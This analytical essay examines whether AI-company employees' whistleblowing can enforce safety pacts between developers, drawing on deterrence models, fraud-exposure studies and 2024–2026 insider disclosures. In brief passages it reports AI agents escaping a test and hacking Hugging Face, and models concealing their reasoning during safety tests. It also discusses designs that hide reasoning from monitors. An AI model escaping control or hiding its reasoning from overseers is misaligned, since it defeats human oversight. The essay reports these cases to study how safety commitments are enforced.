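If the later sanction is as severe as the earlier one, S₂ = S and the condition becomes

S/W ≥ 1/(e^(hT) − 1 + z).

The table shows how large the sanction must then be, as a multiple of the prize.

| Chance of exposure before T | No punishment after T (z = 0) | z = 25% | z = 50% | Certain exposure later (z = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
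| 25% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Even a one-in-four chance of later punishment reduces the required sanction from 19 times the prize to little more than three times. An employee who speaks up a year too late to stop one breach can therefore still help deter the next, provided the developer expects punishment to follow. If exposure continues at rate h indefinitely after T and the company discounts the future at rate r, the effective value of z is h/(r + h), which is one half when r and h are equal.

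All of this depends on S₂ being large. It may be close to S for a prize such as a year's extra sales, since a court can still fine the winner and customers can still leave. But the prize might protect the winner, by giving it enough money or political influence to resist punishment, or by making its product so useful that customers and governments can't do without it. Then S₂ is small and the required multiple is again close to the values in the first column. Much of the disagreement about whether late exposure deters is about how vulnerable the winner of a particular prize would still be.

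### When the sanction is the end of the pact

A voluntary pact has no court to impose S, but the other parties can punish a breach by ceasing to cooperate. The theory of repeated games describes when that threat is enough to deter a breach.

Suppose the parties decide in each round, perhaps each year, whether to keep the pact. A party receives c in a round when everyone cooperates and d in a round when it alone breaches. The others detect a breach in the round it occurs with probability q. Once they detect it, the pact collapses and each party receives P in every later round, where d > c > P. The weight a party puts on the next round relative to the present one is δ, which is close to one for a patient party that expects the competition to continue.

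A party that always cooperates receives c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A party that breaches once receives d now. Then, with probability q, it receives P for ever, worth P/(1 − δ). With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and cooperation continues, worth c/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δ[qP + (1 − q)c]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

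δq(c − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c).

The left-hand side is the expected loss from a collapse, and the right-hand side is the one-off gain from breaching, both measured per round. The same condition applies to a party that plans to breach in every round until someone notices.

When δ = 0.9, the extra gain from a breach is d − c = 3, and the loss from a collapse is c − P = 2 in each round, the condition is 1.8q ≥ 0.3. The parties therefore need at least a 17% chance of detecting a breach in each round. This threshold is low because the collapse is permanent, so a patient party's total loss is δ(c − P)/(1 − δ) = 18, or six times the gain from breaching. Becker's formula, with S = 18 and g = 3, gives the same threshold of one in six.

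The required chance of detection depends heavily on δ. With the same gains and losses, it is 8% at δ = 0.95, 38% at 0.8 and 64% at 0.7. At 0.6 detection has to be certain, and below that no pact can be sustained. A larger gain from a breach also raises the required chance. At δ = 0.9, a party that could gain more than 18 from a single breach would breach even if the others were sure to find out.

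δ can be low because managers are short-sighted, or because the parties think the competition may soon end, which leaves fewer future rounds at stake. If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat of losing future cooperation can fail completely. There is no future cooperation to lose in the last round, so everyone breaches. The parties then have nothing to protect in the round before it, so they breach in that one too, and so on back to the first. Arlen and Kraakman use the same argument to show why a company can't rely on its reputation to convince staff that it will investigate wrongdoing if its relationship with them has a fixed end.

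The threat also has to be believable. If all the parties are worse off after a collapse, they may be tempted to forgive a breach and start again, and a party that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. A fine doesn't have this problem, since a government loses little by collecting it.

### When nobody is sure who cheated

In the calculation above, the parties sometimes miss a breach but never imagine one. Real evidence is less reliable in both directions. Polinsky and Shavell show what this does to a simple fine. Let εA be the chance that someone caught breaking the rule escapes punishment, and εC the chance that someone wrongly suspected suffers it. If the authorities investigate the innocent as often as the guilty, an offender expects to pay p(1 − εA)S and an innocent party expects to pay pεCS. Only the difference deters:

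(1 − εA − εC)pS ≥ g.

Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as letting the guilty go, because it lowers the reward for obeying the rule. If the rates of these two errors are 20% and 10%, a 50% chance of investigation deters only as well as a 35% chance would without errors.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels find it hard to enforce price-fixing agreements, because what looks like a rival's cheating may be an unusual result in the sales data (summarised in Clarke 1983). In Stigler's setting, as Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe it, companies can see how much their rivals sell but not the prices they charge. A company that loses customers therefore can't be sure whether a rival has secretly undercut it or the customers left for another reason.

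*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) instead models a cartel whose members each secretly decide how much to produce but all observe the market price. A low price may mean that a member produced too much, or only that demand was weak. The members keep production low as long as the price stays above an agreed level. When it falls below that level, they all compete hard for a set number of periods and then return to the agreement.

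If this arrangement works, nobody ever cheats, so every price war follows weak demand. The members can work out that no one has cheated, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because cheating would be safe if low prices went unpunished.

The same thing can happen to a safety pact. Let a be the chance in each round that the parties see convincing signs of a breach when there has been none, and q the chance that they see such signs when there has been one. Let v be the average advantage per round of living under the pact compared with its collapse. In the current round the advantage is c − P, and the pact survives into the next round with probability 1 − a, so

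v = (1 − δ)(c − P) + δ(1 − a)v,

which gives v = (1 − δ)(c − P)/(1 − δ + δa). A breach gains (1 − δ)(d − c) in the same units and raises the chance of a collapse by q − a. The pact holds when

δ(q − a)(c − P) ≥ (1 − δ + δa)(d − c).

Without false alarms, a is zero and this condition is the same as the earlier one. With the same numbers as before, the condition simplifies to q ≥ 0.167 + 2.5a, so for each percentage point of false alarms, the parties must detect another 2.5 percentage points of real breaches. They need to detect 29% of breaches in each round if the false alarm rate is 5%, and 67% if it is 20%. If the rate is above a third, no pact is possible even if they detect every breach.

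False alarms are also costly when the pact holds. At 5% a round, a pact that everyone keeps still collapses after 20 rounds on average, and the parties lose 31% of its benefit. They can reduce the loss, as Green and Porter's cartel does, by suspending cooperation for only N rounds. The chance of collapse then matters less, and 1 − δ^N measures by how much. The advantage of the pact becomes

v = (1 − δ)(c − P)/[1 − δ + δa(1 − δ^N)],

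and it deters breaches when δ(q − a)(1 − δ^N)v ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c). If the parties detect 60% of breaches and 5% of rounds bring a false alarm, five rounds of suspension are enough. The parties then lose 16% of the benefit, about half as much as with a permanent collapse.

They also have to choose how much evidence justifies a suspension. Suspending over every rumour will catch more real breaches but also cause more false alarms. The table compares three invented standards of evidence, again with δ = 0.9 and the same gains and losses.

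| What triggers a suspension | False alarms per round | Breaches detected per round | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of the pact's benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 1% | 40% | 6 rounds | 96% |
| Documents or several matching accounts | 5% | 60% | 5 rounds | 84% |
| Any credible rumour | 10% | 70% | 5 rounds | 73% |

The strictest standard misses the most breaches but preserves the most benefit. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce, who wrote in 1992 that punishing more often but less severely is generally less efficient, because weaker evidence is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. For a safety pact, though, a severe response to rare but strong evidence works only if such evidence turns up often enough and a single undetected breach wouldn't do irreparable damage.

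The quality of employees' evidence may therefore matter as much as how often they speak up. A rival that notices a developer's sudden progress can't tell whether it came from a forbidden training run or a good idea, but an engineer with the computing records can. An anonymous claim that "something is wrong" may make a false alarm more likely without making a real breach much easier to prove.

Who receives the evidence also matters. If an employee privately tips off one rival, that rival may stop cooperating. To the others, unaware of the tip, this looks like an unprovoked breach, and they may punish the wrong party. Members of one cartel distrusted each other, so they hired an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. Similarly, an outside evaluator trusted by every party to a pact could check an employee's claim and give them all the same answer.

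## Whether the threat of exposure changes what firms do

The estimate that employees expose about 4% of corporate frauds covers only frauds that companies committed. It leaves out those that managers decided against because they feared their own accountants would expose them. Employees could therefore expose very little fraud and still prevent a lot of it. To find out whether they do, researchers have studied how companies and their customers behave after the risk of exposure by an insider rises.

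### The first leak from a tax haven

On 14 February 2008, German police raided the premises of Klaus Zumwinkel, the chief executive of Deutsche Post, and detained him on charges of tax evasion. The evidence came from Heinrich Kieber, a former computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, who had copied the bank's customer files in 2002 and later sold them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. In *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing*, Johannesen and Stolper (2017) say they know of no earlier leak from a tax haven, so few customers or bankers can have expected one.

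They compared the deposits that foreign households and firms held in 15 tax havens with those in 23 other banking centres. Until the end of 2007, the two groups grew at much the same pace. In the first quarter of 2008, deposits almost stopped growing in the havens but kept growing quickly in the other centres, which opened a gap of more than ten percentage points. The paper calls this a flight of deposits, although on average they mostly stalled rather than shrank.

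Banks' deposits with one another, which have nothing to do with tax evasion, showed no such gap. This suggests that the gap did not arise because the financial crisis, then under way, hurt havens more than other places. The first big US case against a Swiss bank for helping tax evaders began only six months later.

Share prices followed a similar pattern. Johannesen and Stolper studied 38 banking groups whose Swiss operations later came under US investigation for helping tax evaders or admitted possible offences. Over four trading days, their shares lost 2.2% more than market movements would explain. The eight that prosecutors investigated lost 6.1%, and the 30 that came forward voluntarily lost 1.2%. Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion had no such loss. LGT was not in the sample, so investors were marking down banks that had not had a leak themselves. The combined loss was about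 $27 billion, several times what Swiss banks later paid in US penalties.

Later leaks had less effect. The researchers found 12 more occasions up to 2016 when a leak, such as the Panama Papers, made the front page of a leading Swiss newspaper. In those quarters, deposits in havens fell by only about 2.5 points relative to those in other centres, and bank shares dipped by less than 1% and then partly recovered. People searched the internet for related terms about as often as during the first leak, so a lack of publicity does not explain the difference. Johannesen and Stolper think people learned from the first leak that leaks were possible and learned little more from the later ones.

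Their evidence on tax evasion itself is less direct. The figures cover only deposits, which make up about a quarter of the wealth managed in havens. If a nervous customer moved cash into shares within the same secret account, the figures would have shown the same drop in deposits as if the customer had stopped hiding money.

If their explanation is right, an exposure deters others mainly by surprising them. The first employee to reveal a broken safety pact could make every developer think its own staff more likely to leak, but this would have less effect on a developer that already expects leaks. Kieber's files also deterred nobody for six years, until the public heard about them.

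### Rewards and accounting fraud

A reward scheme can raise the risk of exposure even before anyone reports wrongdoing. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to a successful case, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. The programme started in 2011 and applied to all listed US companies at almost the same time, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

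Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found a partial substitute. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, including accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund held shares. Employees of those companies already had a reward to hope for, so the federal programme should have changed less for them. Berger and Lee used them as the comparison group. Their sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*

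Berger and Lee used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have misstated them, rather than counting frauds. At companies newly exposed to rewards, this likelihood fell by 12% to 22% relative to the comparison group, depending on the statistical model. It also fell by 11.5% when companies first became subject to one of the state laws, and the effect was larger where the rewards were larger. States had passed these laws at different times since 1987, which makes it harder to attribute the result to some other part of Dodd-Frank.

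Berger and Lee also estimated how many frauds the programme prevents. They multiplied the middle of their range, 17%, by an earlier estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud, which gives 1.9% of companies. Among 1,000 large companies, 112 would be committing fraud without the programme, and the programme would stop 19 of them. If employees expose 4% of frauds, they would expose four or five of the 112. On these figures, employees prevent about four times as many frauds as they expose.

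That comparison depends on how well the F-score detects misstated accounts. A high score means that a company's accounts resemble those of companies that were found to have misstated theirs. Managers can lower the score by manipulating the accounts less, but perhaps also by manipulating them in less familiar ways. A 17% fall in the score also doesn't necessarily mean 17% fewer frauds. The drop is therefore evidence that managers reacted, but weaker evidence of how many stopped cheating.

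A second study of the same programme, by Wiedman and Zhu, also found that US companies' financial reporting improved. *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog article on their research, adds that companies that lobbied over the programme had weaker internal compliance systems and put less emphasis on reports from employees than companies that did not. The companies that lobbied may have been those with the most to fear from their staff.

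Their fear can't have come from frequent payouts. Chicago Booth reports that the programme received more than 52,000 tips in its first ten years and rewarded 214 people, or about one for every 240 tips.

### After an accusation

Other research follows companies that an employee has already accused. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde (2017) compared 317 large listed companies that faced a complaint to OSHA between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that had no known complaint. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also handles claims of retaliation against people who report financial misconduct. The accused companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively, and the difference lasted at least two years after the year of the complaint. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde attributes this to managers expecting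 closer scrutiny from regulators.

The sample leaves out employees who suffered no retaliation or never complained about it. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* also notes that the accused companies were more likely than others to misreport before they were accused. Companies with unusually inaccurate accounts in one year tend to have better ones later even if no one accuses them, and comparing them with similar companies may not fully correct for this.

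Closer auditing could also explain part of the improvement. Lee and Qin, accounting researchers at the University of Melbourne, found that accused companies paid significantly higher audit fees, even when the accusation had no substance. Companies whose auditors did more work in the year of the accusation were less likely to have to correct that year's accounts later. Managers may have been as willing to cheat as before, but more closely watched. Which explanation is right would hardly matter for a safety pact, as long as somebody was watching the developers. But these changes all follow an accusation, and by then a developer that needed only one secret training run might have finished it.

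Whistleblowers can also increase the penalties for misconduct that is exposed. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examined cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought against companies for misstating their finances, and matched them with 934 allegations that employees made to OSHA between 2002 and 2010. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators opened proceedings sooner.

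An earlier draft indicates the size of these effects, though its sample was different and went back to 1978. A whistleblower raised penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences, according to Compliance Week's *Study*. In the draft, however, whistleblowers lengthened investigation and enforcement by about ten months, JD Supra reported, perhaps because they gave the authorities more to look into. This need not contradict the later finding, since a case can start sooner and still take longer. At a discount rate of 10%, a ten-month delay reduces the value of a penalty by about 8%, so a 30% larger penalty would still deter about 20% more.

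Whistleblowers may be more common in worse cases, which would have brought heavier penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for the number and type of violations, but could not control for everything a prosecutor knows. They also studied only allegations that led to a case, so their results can't show how often regulators ignore a whistleblower.

Investors punish accused companies too. In *Whistle Blowing*, a study of public allegations by employees, share prices fell by 2.8% on average over five days, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. For a company worth $50 billion, the larger fall is a loss of $3.65 billion. Even if exposure were certain, that loss would be well short of the $10 billion prize in the first section's example.

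### Fewer frauds or better hiding places

We can't tell from the number of exposed frauds whether companies have become more honest. Suppose 100 companies cheat and the authorities catch 30. If a new reward cuts the number that cheat to 75 and raises the chance of exposure to 40%, the authorities still catch 30, and the reward seems to have achieved nothing. If all 100 keep cheating but hide it better, so that the chance of exposure falls to 20%, the authorities catch only 20, and the reward looks like a success.

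The clearest evidence of hiding comes from foreign companies. *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor* (Lin, Song and Wang, 2025) uses data from 2005 to 2015 to compare foreign companies that had registered with the SEC, and so came under the reward programme, with others that operated in the US but had not registered. After the programme began, the registered companies reduced their US accounting staff by 7% relative to the others. Their US sales and the rest of their US workforce did not change significantly, so they were not simply shrinking.

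The companies hired fewer accountants in the US and more abroad, but kept the ones they already had, especially senior ones. This pattern suggests that they feared exposure, since a new accountant has little loyalty to the company and will soon know its secrets, and a dismissed one leaves knowing them and resenting the company. The companies' financial reports also got worse, by measures that included the F-score.

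The researchers call this last result suggestive, and their study is a working paper in which they infer motives from staffing decisions. Registered companies may also differ from unregistered ones in ways that statistical matching can't remove. Still, US companies' accounts improved under the same programme while these companies' accounts got worse. Lin and colleagues think this is because US companies have to keep most of their accountants in the country, where the SEC can reach them.

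A whistleblower law can also drive business away. New York's whistleblower law for state taxes deterred tax avoidance as soon as it passed, before any whistleblower had used it, according to a study reported by ScienceBlog. But companies that did little business in New York responded by cutting their operations there.

Managers who can't move their staff can withhold information from them instead. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it to a regulator for a reward. If the reward is moderate, telling the worker is worth the risk. If it is very large, the worker will probably report the defect, so the manager says nothing. The defect then goes unfixed, and larger rewards lead to fewer reports.

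In another model, by Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, rewards reduce misconduct and damage communication at the same time. A manager can divert company money for his own benefit, and his pay rises with the share price. An employee can leak what he tells her about the company's prospects. When the reward for leaking rises, her leaks become more precise and investors pay more attention to them. Stealing then hurts the share price more, so he steals less. But a rosy message to the employee now does more for the share price as well, so he exaggerates more, and she works from worse information. The company's final value is

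ω − β(a − ω)²,

where ω is the cash its project generates, a is what the employee does, which should match ω as closely as possible, and β measures how much a mismatch costs. If β is small, the company gains from the reward because the manager steals less. If β is large enough, the damage from misinformed staff can outweigh that gain.

Training a frontier model probably has a large β, since engineers who don't know what they are building will build it badly. Hiding a forbidden run from the people working on it would therefore seriously harm the work, though hiding only the fact that the run is forbidden might do much less harm.

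Some newer evidence on protection laws is harder to interpret. *The Negative Externality of Whistleblower Protection Legislation for Investor Welfare*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that companies in OECD countries that passed such laws became more prone to sudden collapses in their share price than companies elsewhere. Managers who feared leaks may have hidden bad news until it all came out at once. Alternatively, protected employees may have exposed more bad news, in which case the collapses were a sign that the laws worked. The increase was larger where regulators enforced the rules poorly, which fits the first explanation better.

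### The authority behind the threat

In all these studies, an authority could act on what the insider revealed, which is part of why exposure was a threat. Germany could prosecute the customers in Kieber's files. The SEC can demand documents, question employees and impose financial penalties on companies.

Evidence from foreign companies supports this. They were more likely to move accountants out of the US when their home country had no agreement to share information with American regulators, since such an agreement made moving them less protective. If the regulators' reach matters that much, the measured effects should all be weaker under a voluntary pact, where there is no regulator to act on an employee's disclosure.

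Having an authority to report to is not enough if it ignores the reports. Harry Markopolos reported his concerns about Bernard Madoff's fraud to the SEC five times, starting in 2000, and said that no one would listen until it was far too late. An authority may also rely too much on whistleblowers. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* presents a model in which an enforcer that encourages whistleblowing investigates less when nobody has complained. Auditors then have less reason to be careful, and under some conditions more misstatements go undetected. The parties to a safety pact could make the same mistake if they took silence from a rival's staff as proof that the rival was complying, and cut back outside evaluation to save money.

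### When the first to confess goes free

Competition authorities get cartel members to inform on each other by offering leniency. The first member to confess escapes punishment, and the others receive the full penalty.

Suppose a cartel has two members. Each expects a further profit of G if the cartel continues and a fine of F if the authority learns of it. As an extreme case, assume the authority never finds a cartel by itself. Without leniency, a member that confesses pays F and gains nothing, so neither confesses, and no fine is large enough to deter them.

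With leniency, a member has to consider the chance, t, that its partner is about to confess. If it stays silent, it earns G when the partner is silent too and pays F when the partner confesses, which is worth G(1 − t) − Ft on average. If it confesses, the profit is gone. It pays nothing if the partner is silent, and if both confess at once it has an even chance of being second and paying F, so confessing is worth −Ft/2. Silence is the better choice only when

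t < G/(G + F/2).

If the further profit is $10 million and the fine is $20 million, a member keeps quiet as long as it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 50%. That limit falls to 17% if the fine is $100 million, and to 9% if it is $200 million. So a heavier fine makes each member more worried that the other will confess, even though the authority finds nothing without a confession. Companies that foresee this may decide never to form the cartel.

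The effect may be weaker in practice, since Levenstein and Suslow found that a stronger amnesty policy made no significant difference to cartel break-ups. But their data cover only cartels that prosecutors had caught, and leave out companies that never started one because they didn't trust each other enough.

Cartel members confess to an illegal agreement, but a safety pact is a desirable agreement, and the wrongdoing is secretly breaking it. The only accomplices are therefore the developer's own executives and engineers, and perhaps people at the company that rents it computing power.

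Offering immunity to the first accomplice to come forward could make accomplices distrust one another in the same way. But F in the formula above has to be a penalty that the accomplice personally faces. It is usually zero for an engineer who helps break a voluntary pact, so anyone who expects to gain from the breach will keep quiet unless another accomplice is certain to come forward.

US competition law may even reward employees for exposing a safety pact rather than a breach of it. In 2025 the Justice Department launched a rewards programme for antitrust whistleblowers, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon's *Government Enforcement Actions*. An employee who agreed with the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit might try to claim a reward for exposing a pact to slow down. A colleague who exposed a breach of that pact would have no such programme, unless the developer had also done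 something like misleading its investors about whether it was complying.

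## What employees of AI developers can see and have revealed

The fraud figures apply to AI developers only if their staff are about as able to expose a broken pact as accountants are to expose false accounts. That depends on how many people have to take part in a breach, whether company records would prove it, whether the rule is clear enough for a witness to recognise that it was broken, and whether anyone has a duty to act on a report.

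### Four breaches compared with accounting fraud

Accounting fraud does reasonably well on all four points. Several employees usually know about it, and the false entries stay in the books. Accounting rules can be open to interpretation, but recording a sale that never happened plainly breaks them. Outside auditors have to check the accounts, and the SEC can investigate. The table compares accounting fraud with four ways of breaking a safety pact. The entries for those four are judgements, not measurements.

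| Wrongdoing | People who must take part | Proof in company records | Would a witness recognise it? | Who has a duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | Several, mostly in finance | Strong: false entries | Usually | Auditors, audit committee, SEC |
| Hidden large training run | Probably dozens | Strong: computing logs and bills | Only if they know the limit and the run's full size | Nobody, unless the pact appoints someone |
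| Skipped or weakened safety test | A few | Mixed: missing results, internal messages | A skipped test, yes; a weakened one is open to argument | An outside evaluator, if there is one |
| Poor protection of model weights | Nobody need intend it | Good: security reviews, access records | Only against a specific standard | The company's own security team |
| False report to partners | One or two | Strong: the report beside the internal data | Yes, if they see both | Nobody with power to investigate, unless the report also misleads investors |

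Of the ways to break the pact, a hidden training run involves the most people, but most of the engineers, managers and data-centre staff who work on it see only a piece of it. The developer can also divide the run into smaller jobs, or describe it as a continuation of an earlier run that the pact allowed. So dozens of people may work on it, but only a handful could show that the company broke the pact. The computing logs would give them excellent proof.

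A safety test needs fewer people. If the company skips the test, the testing team will know, but the only evidence may be a missing result. If the company weakens it, there may be many documents but no agreement on what they prove.

Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October 2026, which cited the *New York Times* and is reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). In July, months after the warning, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees had seen the weakness in time and told people who could have fixed it. If a pact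 had required "adequate monitoring", the executives could still have argued that they were complying.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can leave them poorly protected without any conspiracy, just by putting off expensive security work. A written security review would be good evidence of this, but publishing it would show thieves the weaknesses. A conscientious employee therefore has a reason to stay silent that a witness to accounting fraud does not, unless there is someone trustworthy to tell in confidence.

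A false report to the other parties is the breach most like accounting fraud. One executive could write it, and comparing it with the company's own data would prove it false, but the engineers who know the data may never see the report. A listed company publishes its accounts, so any employee can check them against what they know. Parties to a pact could make lying just as risky by showing their staff whatever they send to partners.

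A developer may also make the false statement to investors. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. If a listed developer falsely told shareholders it was keeping a safety commitment, the SEC might be able to take action against it and reward whistleblowers.

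A developer that wanted to cheat could choose the safest breach. Weakening a test would often be safer than hiding a training run, because fewer people would need to know and the company could defend the decision as a matter of judgement.

### Disclosures in 2024

Employees of AI developers have gone public many times, mostly to warn about where the technology is heading. Such warnings may persuade lawmakers, but they give rival developers no evidence that anyone has broken a safety commitment.

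Jan Leike came closer than most employees to showing that an AI developer had broken a safety promise. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and when he resigned in May 2024 he said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* contrasted this with the company's promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. That promise was specific enough to check, and Leike was in a position to know whether OpenAI had kept it. But his phrase doesn't show how far short the company fell, and he spoke only as he was leaving, after disagreeing with its leaders for "quite some time".

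The disclosures about OpenAI's exit agreements were more concrete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The evidence was the agreement itself, so the company could hardly dispute its terms.

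In July of that year, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent staff from raising such concerns, and published its whistleblowing policy in October (Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the dispute). These disclosures changed the company's behaviour within months, but they concerned its treatment of staff rather than a promise to its rivals.

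The June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" warned of risks in general terms. Its 13 signatories, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the signatories, because it covers reports of illegal conduct and the risks they feared were not illegal. Someone who reported a breach of a voluntary pact would have the same problem.

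### Warnings in 2026

Several safety researchers publicly left leading developers in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The resignation with the greatest effect was Jacob Coxon's in September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a forbidden large run would take place, so rivals would want to hear from an employee like him. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". In his resignation post, quoted in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence but named no commitment that either had broken.

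Before going public, Coxon took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role there. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, called him "correct", and The Straits Times reported that his warning drew a broader reaction from lawmakers than earlier staff warnings had. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. His case shows that one employee can get national attention within days without leaking a document. But a rival deciding whether to abandon a pact would have learned almost nothing from him about compliance.

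In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some models had concealed how they reached their answers during safety tests, and some insiders argued that new training should stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Axios's sources gave more detail than Coxon about what happens inside the companies, but a developer can get alarming test results without breaking any of its promises.

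### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni had been trying to arrange a safety pact.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of deception or sabotage. Newer designs might reason for longer while writing down less. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that would hide this reasoning from people. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, which Greenblatt also worked on.

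On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company began looking for the source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. A week later OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them. This account comes mainly from *Wall Street Journal* reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date of the dismissals.

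OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled.

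The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. But he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

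Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, stressed that OpenAI dismissed the three only two days after signing the White House accord, which included a promise to bring in outside evaluators. Koch leads an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral. The podcaster Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, found it suspicious that the three received different reasons at simultaneous meetings, though they may simply have done different things. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why sharing it was a fireable offence.

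Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason that it is keeping private, as employers often do. But its remaining staff have to decide whether to talk to outsiders without knowing exactly why their colleagues lost their jobs. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but their fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

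OpenAI did not accuse the three of exposing a broken pact, and they do not claim to have done so. The case is therefore better evidence of the consequences an employee might face for speaking out than of how often employees expose breaches. It also shows that a pact like Balesni's would be hard to police, because the proof of a breach would be the model's design, which is one of a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Anthropic withholds model architecture even from the METR staff it has let in.

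The story about Astra is probably the closest thing to an early leak of such a breach. It appeared two days before OpenAI began releasing the model, too late to affect its training, and the company could dismiss it as confused. If a pact against opaque designs had existed, the other parties would have had a press report and a denial as evidence.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

Suppose employees have exposed three broken safety commitments. If developers had broken four, employees would have exposed 75% of them. If developers had broken 60, the figure would be 5%. The public record would look the same in both cases.

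Developers also had hardly any pacts with one another before September 2026, so the absence of an exposed breach may only mean that there was nothing to breach. Leike's complaint concerned a promise to his own team, and most of the other cases involved no broken promise. Exposure would look common if every resignation counted as a detection, but if only proven breaches of a pact between rivals counted, none have been exposed, out of an unknown total.

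Researchers could get around this problem for fraud because Arthur Andersen's collapse brought sudden scrutiny to hundreds of companies that had not chosen it. Nothing similar has happened to AI developers. They decide when to admit evaluators, so a developer with something to hide can clean up before the evaluators arrive or refuse to admit them. Even a surprise inspection of every leading developer would cover only a handful of companies.

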